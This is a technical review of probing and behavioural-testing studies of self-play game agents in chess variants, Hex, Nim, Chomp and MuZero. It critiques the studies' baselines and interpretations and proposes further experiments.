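To explain the difference in layers, they suggest that an abstract concept such as a threat to the queen belongs early in the network, whereas check belongs near the outputs because it immediately limits the available moves. This is plausible, but they suggested it after seeing the result, and the opposite pattern would have been easy to explain too, because a chance to capture the queen also immediately affects which move is best.

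### Several definitions of the same concept

Hammersborg and Strümke describe the mate threat in four ways. They define it as "Checkmate is available" in their list of concepts, and as whether the opponent could mate the player to move in a single move in their plot captions. They describe it as whether the agent has a potential mating attack in the results section, and as whether the player has a guaranteed win in the analysis.

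An available checkmate, a mate threatened by the opponent and a guaranteed win are different concepts. In the first case the player to move can win at once, and in the second that player has to defend. A guaranteed win could be many moves away, and recognising every such position requires a solution of the game, which the researchers had only for the 4×5 board. They are therefore unlikely to have used that definition for both agents.

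The results mean different things under the first two definitions. After 50 iterations, the 4×5 agent may have learnt to recognise either its own winning moves or danger. In the first case, the network should give the mating move a high probability and the position a value near +1. In the second, it should favour defensive moves. The published code for the concept functions should show which definition was used.

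Material advantage is also defined inconsistently, as having more pieces than the opponent, having pieces of greater total value, or having a "significant" advantage. A player with a queen against two pawns, for example, has fewer pieces but more material. The inconsistency matters less here because each version is a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold, so all of them are linearly decodable from the board, though their scores could differ.

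### Why the 4×5 agent represents check only weakly

The weak score for check surprised Hammersborg and Strümke. They expected the network to need the concept to predict legal moves, because a player in check may only move the king, capture the attacking piece or block the attack. But the agent seems to play well without it. It draws almost all its games, and their complete search of the 4×5 game shows that a draw is the result of perfect play.

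They suggest that the reason is the ratio of legal to illegal moves, which they say is much smaller on the 4×5 board than on larger ones, but they don't explain the mechanism. One reading is that a player has so few legal moves in any position that check rules out only a few more, so the network gains little by detecting it. They give no counts, but their program generates legal moves, so it could easily count them with and without check on both boards.

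A stronger test would keep the 4×5 board and the network fixed and change the pieces, which the environment allows. Some sets of pieces would give the players many more legal moves than others. If the explanation is correct, agents trained on the games with more legal moves should represent check more strongly.

The 4×5 and 6×6 agents differ in network and training length as well as board size, and either of those other differences could explain the 6×6 agent's better score. Training the 6×6 type of network on the 4×5 board would separate the effect of the board from that of the network. If the score for check were still low, the network's design would be an unlikely cause.

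**The probe may have missed a non-linear representation of check.** Hammersborg and Strümke looked only for linear representations. They acknowledge that networks can represent concepts in other ways, but cite earlier work suggesting that sufficiently deep networks usually represent them linearly. That is less reassuring for the 4×5 network, which starts with only three convolutional layers. A probe with a hidden layer could look for a non-linear representation, but its result would count only if it did better than the same probe on an untrained network.

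The L1 penalty could also hide check in the same way as the capturable queen. A layer could represent check perfectly with one activation per square, equal to 1 when the player's king is in check there. If the king were equally likely to be on any square, each activation would be 1 in 2.5% of the balanced data set on the 4×5 board and 1.4% on the 6×6 board. Both figures are below the 4% threshold for a penalty of 0.01, so the probe would miss this representation on both boards.

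The penalty alone should therefore hurt probing of the 6×6 agent more, which is the opposite of what happened. But the threshold falls as activations get larger, and skip connections can produce larger activations because each layer adds to the previous one. If the 6×6 agent's activations were 3 instead of 1, the threshold would fall to 1.3%, and the probe could detect check in that agent but not in the 4×5 one. Rescaling the activations and trying several penalties would test this without any new training.

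The network may not need to recognise check, because the full agent's search considers only legal moves and so can always get out of check anyway. Check may also be rare in training if the agent has settled into a few drawish lines, which would leave the network few examples to learn from. Counting the checks in the training games would show how many examples it had.

The most informative test would be to run the network without search on positions where the player is in check, and measure how much probability its policy gives to illegal moves before the program removes them. If nearly all the probability is on legal replies, the network must distinguish these positions in some way that the probe missed. A lot of probability on illegal moves would confirm that the network represents check poorly.

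**The agent may not play optimally.** Two copies of an agent can draw because both play perfectly or because both overlook the same wins. Hammersborg and Strümke also cite the validation loss, which stopped improving. This shows that the agent had settled on a style of play, but that style could still be wrong. Each of the few games that didn't end in a draw must have contained at least one mistake, although the noise in self-play may have caused it.

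With the complete solution, a researcher can look up whether the agent's move in each position preserves the best result still available. If the agent makes more mistakes when it is in check than when it isn't, the weak representation harms its play, and there is no puzzle to explain.

### Why the 6×6 agent has concepts before training

Surprisingly, probes can also detect material advantage and the mate threat in the 6×6 network while its parameters are still random. Hammersborg and Strümke attribute this to the network's size and its skip connections, which can carry information from the board through many layers without learning.

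Carrying the board forward unchanged accounts well for material advantage but not for the mate threat, because no weighted sum of the raw inputs can identify a mate threat in every position. The same was true of check in the king-and-rook example.

The size of the network might affect probe scores even without training. If some of the network's random combinations of the inputs happen to help the probe, more filters would give higher scores.

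A simpler possibility is that the probe detects material instead of mate. Suppose the concept is that the player to move can give checkmate, and this player is ahead in material in 80% of the positive positions and 45% of the negative ones. A probe that used only material would be right 67.5% of the time and get a chance-corrected score of 0.35. Matching the positive and negative positions for material would remove this shortcut. If the untrained network's score then fell to about zero, the probe had not been detecting mate threats.

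Hammersborg and Strümke don't report fitting their probes to the input planes, and this missing baseline is the study's most obvious omission. The baseline would need to be run both with and without the L1 penalty. With a penalty of 0.01, the probe starts using an input only if the percentages of positive and negative positions in which that input is 1 differ by at least 8 points. Few combinations of piece and square may differ by that much.

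The proposed role of skip connections is even easier to test. Researchers could probe hundreds of random networks on the existing positions, with and without skip connections and with 32 or 64 filters. None of the networks would have to play a game. This would also show whether the early scores are typical or specific to one set of random parameters.

Until somebody does this, the 6×6 agent's scores for these two concepts are weak evidence of what it learnt from self-play. The 4×5 agent's scores are easier to interpret because they start low, although part of the rise in its material score may come only from the network gathering information from many squares into a few activations.

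### What the probe for a queen threat detects

The concept of a threat to the opponent's queen appears in both agents during training, so it looks like the clearest success of the four. But a probe for this concept could also rely on a shortcut, because every position where the opponent has no queen is labeled negative. Suppose these make up 40% of the negative positions. A probe that predicted a threat whenever the opponent had a queen would be right about all the positive positions and 40% of the negative ones, for an accuracy of 70% and a score of 0.40.

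No such shortcut exists for check, because both kings are always on the board. This could partly explain why the 4×5 agent scores better on the threat to the queen than on check, although the two concepts are geometrically similar. However, the shortcut should also help in the untrained 6×6 network, because the presence of a queen is a weighted sum of the inputs, and Hammersborg and Strümke don't list the queen threat among the concepts readable there. The L1 penalty might hide the shortcut's effect before training, since the queen can be on any of 36 squares. Using only positions in which the opponent has exactly one queen would remove the shortcut.

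In a follow-up on the same 6×6 agent, Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Concept backpropagation*, tried to make visible what a probe relies on. They point out that a probe may succeed by using different information from the function that supplied its labels. Their method takes a position $s$ and looks for a slightly changed position $s'$ that produces a chosen output $o$ from the probe. It minimises

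$$\lambda_1\,\big|g(\mathbf{h}(s')) - o\big| + \lambda_2\,d(s,s')$$

where $g$ is the probe, $\mathbf{h}(s')$ is the layer's activations for the changed position, and $d$ measures how different the two positions are. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between reaching the chosen output and leaving the position alone. In chess, $d$ counts the pieces added and removed, and it includes a penalty from a second network that recognises illegal positions. The parameters of the agent and the probe stay fixed. Gradients pass back through both to show which changes to the board would raise the probe's output.

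If the probe detects real threats, the method should add an attacker or clear the line between an attacker and the queen. It did produce a threat in most of the examples, but it often made other changes. In one example, it removed a rook and a knight that had nothing to do with the attack. Hammersborg and Strümke strongly suspect that this happens because pieces can't be added or removed by degrees, which makes the optimisation difficult, but they say the network's representation might be partly responsible.

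Putting the removed rook back and running the probe again could distinguish these explanations. If the probe's output stayed the same, the removal was a leftover from the optimisation. If the output fell, the probe was using the rook, and its high score would partly reflect something other than the threat. The paper also describes the target in one place as a threat to the queen of the player to move and in another as a threat to the opponent's queen, which makes the results harder to judge.

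The method measures how the probe responds to a changed board, not whether the agent plays differently.

### Detecting a concept and knowing its use

Hammersborg and Strümke give this warning in the 2022 study. Both agents represent material advantage, which people use to predict who will win. The researchers think the agents likely connect material with winning too, but say their results can't guarantee it.

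In a later master's thesis from the same university, NTNU in Norway, Erik Storås Sommer probed a self-play Go agent for concepts, including some that unfold over several moves (*From Static to Dynamic Concept Detection in Sequential Decision-Making*, 2024). He also added hand-written concept functions to the agent's reward, and the agent learnt better than it did with the standard reward for winning and losing. The concepts can therefore help an agent when a programmer supplies them, but this doesn't show whether an agent uses similar representations that it develops on its own.

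Because 4×5 chess is solved, it offers a good test of whether the network relies on material to evaluate positions. In some positions, the player with more material is losing against perfect play. If the network overestimates that player's chances, and does so more as the material lead grows, it is probably relying on material much as a human beginner does. If its estimates follow the true results instead, it is using something more accurate than material, even though a probe can still read material from its activations.

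## Probes with behavioural tests: Hex and games with exact solutions

Researchers can test whether an agent can use a concept by giving it a position where the concept decides the game and seeing what it plays. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* uses both such behavioural tests and probes on an agent that plays Hex. In Nim, Chomp and Connect Four, a program can calculate the best moves in any position, so researchers can check every move an agent makes.

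### Hex, bridges and dead cells

In Hex, the players take turns placing a piece on any empty cell of a board of hexagons. Black wins by connecting the top edge to the bottom edge with an unbroken chain of pieces, and white wins by connecting the left edge to the right. Pieces never move or leave the board. The game can't end in a draw, and black, who moves first, wins with perfect play.

Most cells in Hex touch six others. Two black pieces form a *bridge* if they don't touch but share two empty neighbouring cells. If white plays in one of these cells, black plays in the other and connects the pieces. White can't separate them, so a good player treats them as already connected.

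A *dead cell* is an empty cell that can't affect who wins, whichever player fills it. For example, an empty cell is dead if black has pieces on four consecutive neighbours and the other two neighbours are empty. A white chain could pass through the cell only by entering from one of the empty neighbours and leaving by the other. But those two touch each other, so white doesn't need the cell. Black's four pieces already form a chain, so black doesn't need it either.

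*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* takes nine concepts from strategy guides for Hex players. It calls a concept *short-term* on boards where chains already connect the pattern to the player's edges, so that using the concept wins the game at once, and *long-term* on boards where the pattern stands alone. The table combines the paper's description of the results with the labels from its bar chart of selectivity, which gives no exact values.

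| Concept | Meaning | Boards probed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge, crescent, trapezoid, span | Patterns that guarantee a connection between pieces | Both | High for short-term boards, slightly lower for long-term |
| Edge | A pattern that guarantees a connection to an edge | Short-term | High |
| Ladder escape | A piece that lets the attacker win a race along an edge | Short-term | Low |
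| Ladder bottleneck | A formation that lets the defender win the race | Short-term | Low |
| Dead cell | A cell that can't affect the result | Long-term | Lower than for most patterns |
| Captured cell | A cell whose owner can make it dead if the opponent plays there | Long-term | Lower than for most patterns |

### What the probes found

Jones trained the main agent on a 9×9 board. Its network has eight layers of 512 units each, and its search uses 64 simulations per move. The researchers probed 21 checkpoints. For each concept, they generated 2,500 boards, using about 2,000 to fit the probe and 500 to score it.

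Selectivity compares a probe's accuracy on real and shuffled boards. Filters that combine neighbouring cells could make it positive even in an untrained network, but Jones's network has no such filters, because each cell has its own weights into the first layer. With random weights, the network treats all pairs of cells alike, so its selectivity should be about zero before training. High selectivity after training is therefore good evidence of learning.

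With only 500 held-out boards, small differences in selectivity between concepts are unreliable. A selectivity of 0.25, for example, has a margin of error of roughly 0.05.

The probes detect the two ladder concepts easily, but selectivity is low because they also do well on the shuffled boards. The researchers suggest that they do well there because ladders run along the edges and so have few possible configurations. The low selectivity therefore doesn't show that the agent failed to learn the concepts.

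By the end of training, probes for long-term boards do best in the middle layers and probes for short-term boards in the last layers. Agents with two and four layers show the same pattern. The researchers suggest that short-term concepts may depend on more of the board and so need more layers of computation, or that they may be close to the output because they directly determine the next move.

However, dead and captured cells appear only in the long-term group, and edges and ladders only in the short-term group. Comparing only the four patterns that appear in both groups would remove this difference.

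A simpler explanation for the late layers is that the probe may be detecting a won game rather than a bridge. Black can win immediately on a short-term board with a bridge. If scattering the bridge's pieces removes that win, detecting a won game is enough to separate the two sets of boards. The last layers should be good at this because the network's value output has to predict who wins. The bridge probe could be tested on boards where a crescent completes the chain, and a positive result there would indicate that it is detecting the win.

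### One bridge test, move by move

The behavioural tests use 100 boards per concept. For a bridge, the program builds each board like this:

1. It places the two black pieces of a bridge at a random position, with A and B empty.
2. It connects one piece to the top edge and the other to the bottom edge with black chains. The bridge is now the only gap.
3. It adds white chains from the left and right edges, ending next to the gap. White would win by filling both A and B.
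4. It adds as few random pieces as it needs to make the position legal.

White then plays A, and the agent has to reply for black. If it plays B, it completes its chain, wins and passes the test. If it plays anywhere else, white plays B and wins. For the larger patterns, the test specifies other forcing moves and expected replies.

The researchers made the positions this strict because the agent often doesn't take the quickest win. Its training loss rewards a win equally whether it takes one more move or twenty. In one self-play position, black was certain to win and almost every move had an estimated value above 0.98. The agent took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations from that position. When the researchers left out the white chains, the agent passed fewer tests because it could take a longer route and still win.

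By the end of training, the agent can use all the positive concepts (every concept except dead and captured cells) to win the test games. The researchers acknowledge that "interrupt the opponent's soon-to-be-winning chain" would describe the right reply in every positive test. They note that pass rates differ between concepts, which suggests that the particular pattern matters, but admit that the differences are small.

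The bridge test is especially open to this objection. Once white has played A, black only has to find a move that completes a chain, which doesn't require recognising a bridge. The network's evaluation before white plays A would be better evidence that it recognises the bridge. Researchers could compare its value output on pairs of boards with white to move, where B is empty on one board and holds a white piece on the other. Black is winning on the first board, but white can win on the second by playing A.

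### Does search find concepts before the network?

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* concludes that search discovers concepts first and that the network learns to encode them later. The evidence comes from three measurements:

| Measurement | What counts as correct | Result of random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate with search | The full agent chooses the expected move | A few per cent or less |
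| Pass rate of the policy alone | The network gives the expected move the highest probability | A few per cent or less |
| Probe accuracy | A linear probe detects the pattern in a layer's activations | 50% |

The pass rate with search rises before that of the policy alone. The two rates are comparable because they use the same boards and definition of success. The full agent can therefore find the right move before the network ranks it first, though the network may already contain some information about that move.

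Suppose the network gives B a probability of 5% and another move 30%. The policy alone then fails the test. Under the selection rule Braun gives, if all the other moves look equally good, the search tries a move with probability $p$ within about $1/p$ simulations, so it would try B within about 20 of its 64 simulations. B ends the game, so its value of exactly +1 comes from the rules, and the search spends most of its remaining simulations on that move. The agent passes with search because the network had already given B some probability.

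Even a network that spread its probability equally over 60 legal moves would give B 1.7%, which might be enough. A pass with search is therefore weak evidence that anything in the agent represents a bridge. (The pass rates improve only about halfway through training, so early networks presumably steered the search towards other moves.)

Another result suggests that the network may contribute early. The researchers recorded how often the correct move scored more than one standard deviation above the average for all moves. This measure starts to rise before the pass rates do. They call the information behind it "pre-conceptual". They don't specify whether the scores come from the policy or the search. If they come from the policy, the network had begun to favour the correct moves before the search could reliably find them.

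To compare the behavioural tests with the probes, the researchers found the checkpoint at which each measurement first improved by 5% over its baseline. The behavioural tests reached this threshold earlier, though both measurements stopped improving near the end of training.

But a 5% increase means different things on the two scales. Suppose the pass rate rises from 2% to 100% during training and the probe's accuracy rises from 70% to 95%. A five-point increase is about a twentieth of the total rise in the pass rate, but a fifth of the total rise in accuracy. Even if both curves had always completed the same fraction of their total rise, the pass rate would cross the threshold first. If 5% means a relative increase, the problem is worse, because the pass rate would only have to go from 2% to 2.1%, while the accuracy would have to go from 70% to 73.5%.

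It would be fairer to compare the checkpoints at which each curve completes half of its own rise. The researchers also don't specify whether their behavioural curve shows the pass rate with search or with the policy alone. The claim that search comes first needs the policy's curve too, because the policy is part of the network.

The first layers might also represent bridges in a non-linear form that later layers can use but a linear probe can't detect, in which case the policy would improve before the probe's accuracy did. So the order of the curves is compatible with the researchers' account but doesn't establish it.

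The researchers acknowledge that they ran no causal test. They also didn't check whether the agent fails on the same boards where the probe fails. Running the probes on the behavioural test boards at a checkpoint from the middle of training, when the agent passes about half the tests, would at least show whether the mistakes coincide.

### Useless moves

Each test for dead and captured cells starts from a board that contains such a cell, and the agent plays against itself to the end of the game. The agent fails if it ever fills the cell, which is a useless move. At the end of training, it still fails 25% of the tests.

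This figure is for whole games, so it needs a baseline. If a game lasted another 20 moves on a board with 50 empty cells, random players would fill a particular cell in 40% of games. A failure rate of 25% would then be better than random play, but not by much.

A useless move also doesn't prove that the agent fails to recognise a dead cell. If the agent is already certain to win, the move doesn't change the result, and the training loss doesn't penalise the delay. The lower selectivity for these concepts suggests that the network represents them less clearly, perhaps also because they rarely affect the result. A researcher could test whether the agent recognises dead cells by using positions where wasting one move turns a win into a loss. An agent that recognised dead cells should avoid them there.

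### The shape of the board in the first layer

The network receives the board as a list of numbers, with nothing to indicate which cells touch. The researchers looked for this information directly in the weights of the first layer. If $\mathbf{w}_q$ contains the 512 weights through which a piece of the player to move on cell $q$ affects that layer, the similarity of two cells is

$$\mathbf{w}_q^{\top}\mathbf{w}_r$$

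A large positive value means that pieces on cells $q$ and $r$ affect the layer in similar ways. The similarity between real neighbours increases during training. By the 15th of 20 checkpoints, the most similar cells nearly match the real neighbours. They later match completely, then deviate slightly. Some of the deviation is along the player's own edges, where cells two steps apart become similar. The researchers suggest this is because the edge connects them.

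This is stronger evidence of learning than a single probe score, because the random starting weights don't favour neighbouring cells. It also comes from the weights that the network applies to every board, not from a separate model that could have learned the pattern itself. It doesn't show how the later layers use the similarity.

The board's layout starts to appear in the network about halfway through training, at around the same time as the other concepts and after the first improvements in the behavioural tests. The researchers had thought the network might learn the layout first and the patterns afterwards. They conclude from the results that simple and complex concepts develop in parallel.

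### Nim: winning without the rule

Behavioural tests cover only the patterns researchers thought to build. Jones's agent won 92.2% of its games as black against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Black can always win, so the agent made at least one mistake in each game it lost, but researchers can't tell where from the win rate. With an exact solution, they can check every position for mistakes.

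In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained AlphaZero-style agents on Nim. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Nim is an *impartial* game because both players have the same moves available in any position, unlike in chess, where each player moves only their own pieces.

To find the best move, write the heap sizes in binary and check whether each column contains an odd or even number of ones. The smallest game in the study starts with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9:

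| Heap | 8s | 4s | 2s | 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Nim-sum (1 if odd) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The player to move loses against perfect play if the nim-sum is zero. Otherwise they can win by making it zero, which here means taking the whole heap of nine.

Each column is a parity problem, and neural networks have difficulty learning parity from examples. Covering one heap in Nim can remove all information about the result, whereas half of a chess board usually gives some idea of who is winning. A network therefore can't learn the Nim rule by gradually improving a rough approximation.

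Zhou and Riis distinguish two levels of skill. A *champion* gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, while an *expert* finds the best move in every legal position. A champion can succeed with much less knowledge than an expert if it can steer each game towards positions it knows.

The five-heap agent gives the right first move a probability of 97.9%. But with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, it gives a losing move 97.4%, and more than four million simulations don't correct the mistake. Only about nine of those simulations try the winning move, which is to take seven counters from the heap of nine.

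Zhou and Riis attribute the failure mainly to the policy's overconfidence, but their figures suggest the value network is also at fault. The search visited the winning move once in its first 64 simulations and had not returned to it after 65,536. If the value network had evaluated the resulting position as lost for the opponent, the search would probably have returned to the move.

In a six-heap position, the four moves with the highest policy probabilities were all losing, but the search found the winning move by 65,536 simulations. From the seven-heap starting position it found no winning move in over four million. (The paper lists taking seven counters from the heap of nine as one of the three winning moves. This is a mistake: the nim-sum would be 4, and the correct number is three.)

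Zhou and Riis also report how accurately the value network predicts whether a position is won. Its accuracy reached 90% with five heaps and just over 60% with six, and stayed near 50% with seven. They compare these figures with a misleading baseline, random guessing at 50%.

However, most Nim positions are wins for the player to move. A position is lost only if its nim-sum is zero, and for any sizes of the other four heaps, at most one size of the seven-counter heap gives that sum. Only 384 of the 3,840 positions in the five-heap game are lost, so a program that always predicted a win would also be 90% accurate. With seven heaps, it would be about 94% accurate on a uniform random sample. The result for seven heaps still shows that the value network learnt little, but the 90% for five heaps may not show any learning. A balanced test set, like those used for chess probes, would show whether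 the network had learnt anything about the five-heap game.

The policy results don't depend on this baseline. With five heaps, the policy chooses winning moves much more often than a random policy does, but with seven it is barely better than random. The seven-heap agent's Elo rating against earlier versions of itself still rose for about 420 training iterations, so a rising rating is poor evidence that an agent has learnt the principle behind a game.

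To find the cause, Zhou and Riis replaced the five-heap agent's network with lookup tables, which store a separate entry for every position. After the same training, the policy table was about 80% accurate, roughly double the policy network's accuracy. The games therefore contained useful information that the network failed to learn.

In another experiment, Zhou and Riis gave each player their own heaps. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, and the agent learnt it within ten iterations. They see this as evidence that parity is the obstacle in ordinary Nim. But "always take one" is so simple that almost any learner should find it, so the experiment doesn't distinguish the effect of parity from that of general difficulty. They used one type of network, an LSTM, which reads the heaps in order although their order doesn't matter. They say they aimed to diagnose the difficulty,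 not to prove that AlphaZero-style agents can't master Nim.

### Chomp: where exact play breaks down

*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) compared agents against exact solvers in Chomp and Connect Four. Chomp starts with a rectangle of squares. Players take turns choosing a square and removing it, along with every remaining square that is neither above it nor to its left. The player who takes the top-left square loses.

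Chomp is impartial, like Nim, so every position $s$ has a *Grundy value*:

$$g(s) = \text{mex}\{g(s') : s' \text{ is reachable from } s \text{ in one move}\}$$

The "mex" of a set is the smallest non-negative whole number that isn't in it. A position with Grundy value $n$ is equivalent to a Nim heap of $n$ counters. The player to move loses if the value is zero and otherwise can win by moving to a position with value zero.

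The 2×2 board illustrates the calculation. If only the poisoned square remains, the value is 0. If one other square remains beside or below it, the only safe move leads to 0, so the value is mex{0} = 1. If both of those squares remain, forming an L, each safe move leads to a position with value 1, so the value is mex{1} = 0. From the full board, a player can move to the L (0) or to either two-square position (1), so its value is mex{0, 1} = 2. The winning move is to take the bottom-right square and leave the L.

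In one example game on a 9×9 board and one on a 10×10 board, the standard AlphaZero agent matched the solver on every winning turn, nine in the first game and ten in the second. A player can win on a square board by taking the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves two equal arms, and then copying each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. The agent followed this simple strategy in both games, so its perfect play didn't require a general ability to recognise positions with Grundy value zero.

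The agent did much worse on a non-square rectangular board, where copying doesn't work. Kong and colleagues tested it on 60 full games per board, using three training runs with different seeds, and on positions reached by random moves. The percentages exclude positions where the solver defines no best move, such as lost positions in Chomp.

| Game | Training | Best moves in full games | Games without a mistake | Best moves in random positions |
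|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp 9×10 | Standard | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp 9×10 | Recent positions added to input | 48.3% | 0 of 60 | 6 of 34 |
| Chomp 9×10 | Solver's moves added to loss | 94.8% | 34 of 60 | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp 10×11 | Standard | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 14 of 35 |
| Chomp 10×11 | Recent positions added to input | 46.3% | 0 of 60 | 10 of 35 |
| Chomp 10×11 | Solver's moves added to loss | 100% | 60 of 60 | 29 of 35 |
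| Connect Four | Standard | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 33 of 56 |
| Connect Four | Solver's moves added to loss | 84.9% | 0 of 60 | 43 of 56 |

The standard Chomp agent's first move was wrong in every full game on both rectangular boards. Its play became reliable only when few squares were left.

The contrast with the square boards is smaller when only example games are compared. Kong and colleagues also give one example game for each rectangular board, and in each the standard agent chose a best move on 10 of 13 winning turns (77%), well above its average over 60 games. A similar test of many games on the square boards might also find mistakes that the example games don't show.

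Queen Mary University of London's online demonstration *NIM* explains that a Nim network that also receives the previous position can learn from the opponent's last move how to restore a nim-sum of zero. If the nim-sum was zero before that move, the new nim-sum depends only on the heap that changed. Kong and colleagues gave their Chomp agent the three most recent positions, but it did no better in full games on the 10×11 board and worse on the 9×10 board. They point out that a single Chomp move can remove a large area, so the change doesn't give such a simple clue.

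**The solver's moves as training targets.** Kong and colleagues also added an auxiliary loss to the standard training loss $l$:

$$l_{\text{new}} = l - \mu\,\mathbf{q}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p}$$

Here $\mathbf{p}$ is the network's policy, and $\mathbf{q}$ is a target that puts nearly all the probability on the solver's best moves. The added term is their cross-entropy, weighted by a constant $\mu$. The agent still generates its own games, and its search and value targets stay the same.

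Adding the solver's moves to the agent's loss produced perfect full games on the 10×11 board. The standard agent has the same network design, so its mistakes there aren't due to a lack of network capacity. In Nim, by contrast, Zhou and Riis blame the network's difficulty with parity. The agent trained with the solver's moves doesn't learn only from its own games, so its success doesn't show what self-play alone can achieve.

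The improved agent may also be a champion without being an expert. On the 10×11 board it made no mistakes in games from the normal start, yet it missed the best move in 6 of 35 random positions. On the 9×10 board it found the best move in all 34 random positions but made a mistake in 26 of 60 full games. Random moves quickly shrink a Chomp board, so many of the random positions may have been easy.

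In Connect Four, the auxiliary loss delayed the first mistake from about the second move to about the sixth on average, but every game still contained a mistake. Kong and colleagues suggest that a good Chomp move simplifies the rest of the game, whereas a Connect Four position can remain complicated for many moves.

They suspect that self-play provides too weak a training signal. When both players make mistakes, a player can win from a lost position, and the value network then learns the wrong result. In standard Connect Four this happened in 14.4% of the lost positions, compared with 3.1% and 4.3% on the two rectangular Chomp boards. These figures exclude wrong results from winning positions, which are probably more common in Chomp, since the agent plays a losing move on about half of its turns in winning positions.

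Too little training is another possible explanation. Each standard Chomp agent learnt from only 7,000 games, compared with 25,000 for Hammersborg and Strümke's 4×5 chess agent. Kong and colleagues say that future work should vary the search budget and the network, and a longer training run would be just as useful. The training losses had levelled off, but that doesn't rule out later improvement.

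Neither Kong and colleagues nor Zhou and Riis probed their agents. "Grundy value zero" would make a good concept for a probe because it is a yes-or-no property that a program can compute, even though a person can't easily see it on the board. The Chomp agents with and without the auxiliary loss would be useful to compare because they share a network design but play very differently. If a probe could detect the concept equally well in both, its score would be weak evidence of how well an agent can use the concept.

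## Probing for future positions and other players' goals

A chess or Hex network receives the whole board as input, so researchers could calculate every concept in the earlier studies from that input. Other probing targets are missing from the current input, such as a position several moves ahead, another agent's destination, an opponent's cards, or the agent's own later moves. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for the agent's own later moves in agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban.

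With such a target $c$, the current observation $o_t$ leaves some uncertainty. An agent with memory computes its activations $\mathbf{h}_t$ from everything it has observed and done, so the data processing inequality becomes

$$I(c;\mathbf{h}_t) \le I(c;\,o_1,a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},o_t)$$

The right-hand side can be larger than $I(c;o_t)$. An agent without memory has only $o_t$ to predict from, so if a probe predicts the target better than any method could from $o_t$ alone, the agent must have kept information from earlier.

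*Neural Predictive Belief Representations* (2018) uses a separate classifier to read an agent's position and orientation from its memory as it moves around a small grid room that it can't see all of. When the agent saw the top wall at step 32, the classifier's prediction narrowed to three neighbouring states. It narrowed to one about 20 steps later, after the agent's further moves had ruled out the others.

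Successful decoding is much weaker evidence that the network has inferred the target if the target can be predicted from a visible cue. For example, if an opponent picks up the queen of hearts in full view and the network's input lists all such pick-ups, a probe can decode that card even if the network has inferred nothing. The right baseline is therefore a method that makes good use of the visible cues, which is often much more accurate than guessing.

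### MuZero's imagined positions

AlphaZero's search uses the rules to work out the position after each move it considers. MuZero, its successor, searches with a model of the game that it learns during self-play. Its network has three parts:

$$\mathbf{m}_0 = R(s_t), \qquad \mathbf{m}_{k+1} = D(\mathbf{m}_k, a_k), \qquad (\mathbf{p}_k, v_k) = P(\mathbf{m}_k)$$

The representation network $R$ turns the current position into a list of numbers called a *hidden state*. The dynamics network $D$ takes a hidden state and an imagined move and produces the next hidden state. The prediction network $P$ gives a policy and a value for any hidden state. To choose a move, the agent does the following:

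1. $R$ encodes the real board as $\mathbf{m}_0$.
2. The search follows promising moves down the tree, much as in AlphaZero, until it reaches a move it hasn't tried. $D$ produces the hidden state after that move.
3. $P$ evaluates the new hidden state, and the search carries the value back up the tree.
4. After the last simulation, the agent plays a move on the real board. On its next turn, $R$ encodes the new position from scratch.

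Steps 2 and 3 don't use the rules, so the search can simulate placing a stone on an occupied point or making further moves after a player has won.

In training, MuZero encodes a position from a finished game and applies $D$ once for each of the next few moves that the players made. The loss includes AlphaZero's policy and value terms at every step, but no term compares the hidden state with the board. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced MuZero, notes that the agent can invent whatever internal rules lead to the most accurate planning. The hidden state after five imagined moves might therefore contain the future board, or only enough information to choose a move and predict the winner.

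In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero agents on 9×9 Go, 15×15 Gomoku (five in a row wins) and three Atari games. They added a decoder, a network that converts a hidden state back into a board. They then fed the moves of real games into each agent's learned model, decoded the hidden states it predicted, and compared each decoded board with the true one.

Unlike a probe, this decoder trained together with the agent. Its error was part of the agent's loss:

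$$L = L_{\text{MuZero}} + \lambda_d \sum_{k=0}^{5} \text{error}\big(s_{t+k},\, \hat{s}_{t+k}\big)$$

Here $\hat{s}_{t+k}$ is the board decoded after $k$ imagined moves. Training therefore rewarded hidden states that contained the board up to five moves ahead. The results show that MuZero's hidden states can hold a future board, but an ordinary MuZero agent might not store one.

The decoder doesn't seem to have changed how well the agents play. Agents with a decoder did rate higher in 200-game matches against agents without one, by 89 Elo points in Go and 49 in Gomoku, equivalent to scores of about 62% and 57%. But Go agents trained with other decoder settings ranged from 81 points below the agent without a decoder to 131 above it, with no clear trend.

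Guei and colleagues already have the agents without decoders, so they could freeze one and fit a decoder afterwards. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* does something similar with learned simulators of the Atari games Breakout and Pong, and finds that linear probes can read object positions. However, a simulator has to reproduce the game, whereas MuZero only has to predict what its search uses.

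The decoded Go and Gomoku boards are accurate after a few imagined moves but blurry after 20. Some Gomoku boards contain blurry, misplaced stones even before any imagined moves, which Guei and colleagues attribute to Gomoku's larger board. The decoder also does worse on positions from the start of training, which the final agent rarely encounters. Across 500 recent games, the errors in the decoded boards, policies and values generally grow with the number of imagined moves, though less than in the Atari games.

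The accurate Gomoku boards are less impressive because they can be derived from the current board and the moves. Five moves change only five of the 225 points, so a copy of the current board would be 98% correct. The dynamics network also receives the moves, and adding one stone per move gives the exact board. Go is a better test because moves can capture stones, so the network has to work out which ones to remove. Separate error rates for captured stones would show whether it has learnt the capture rule.

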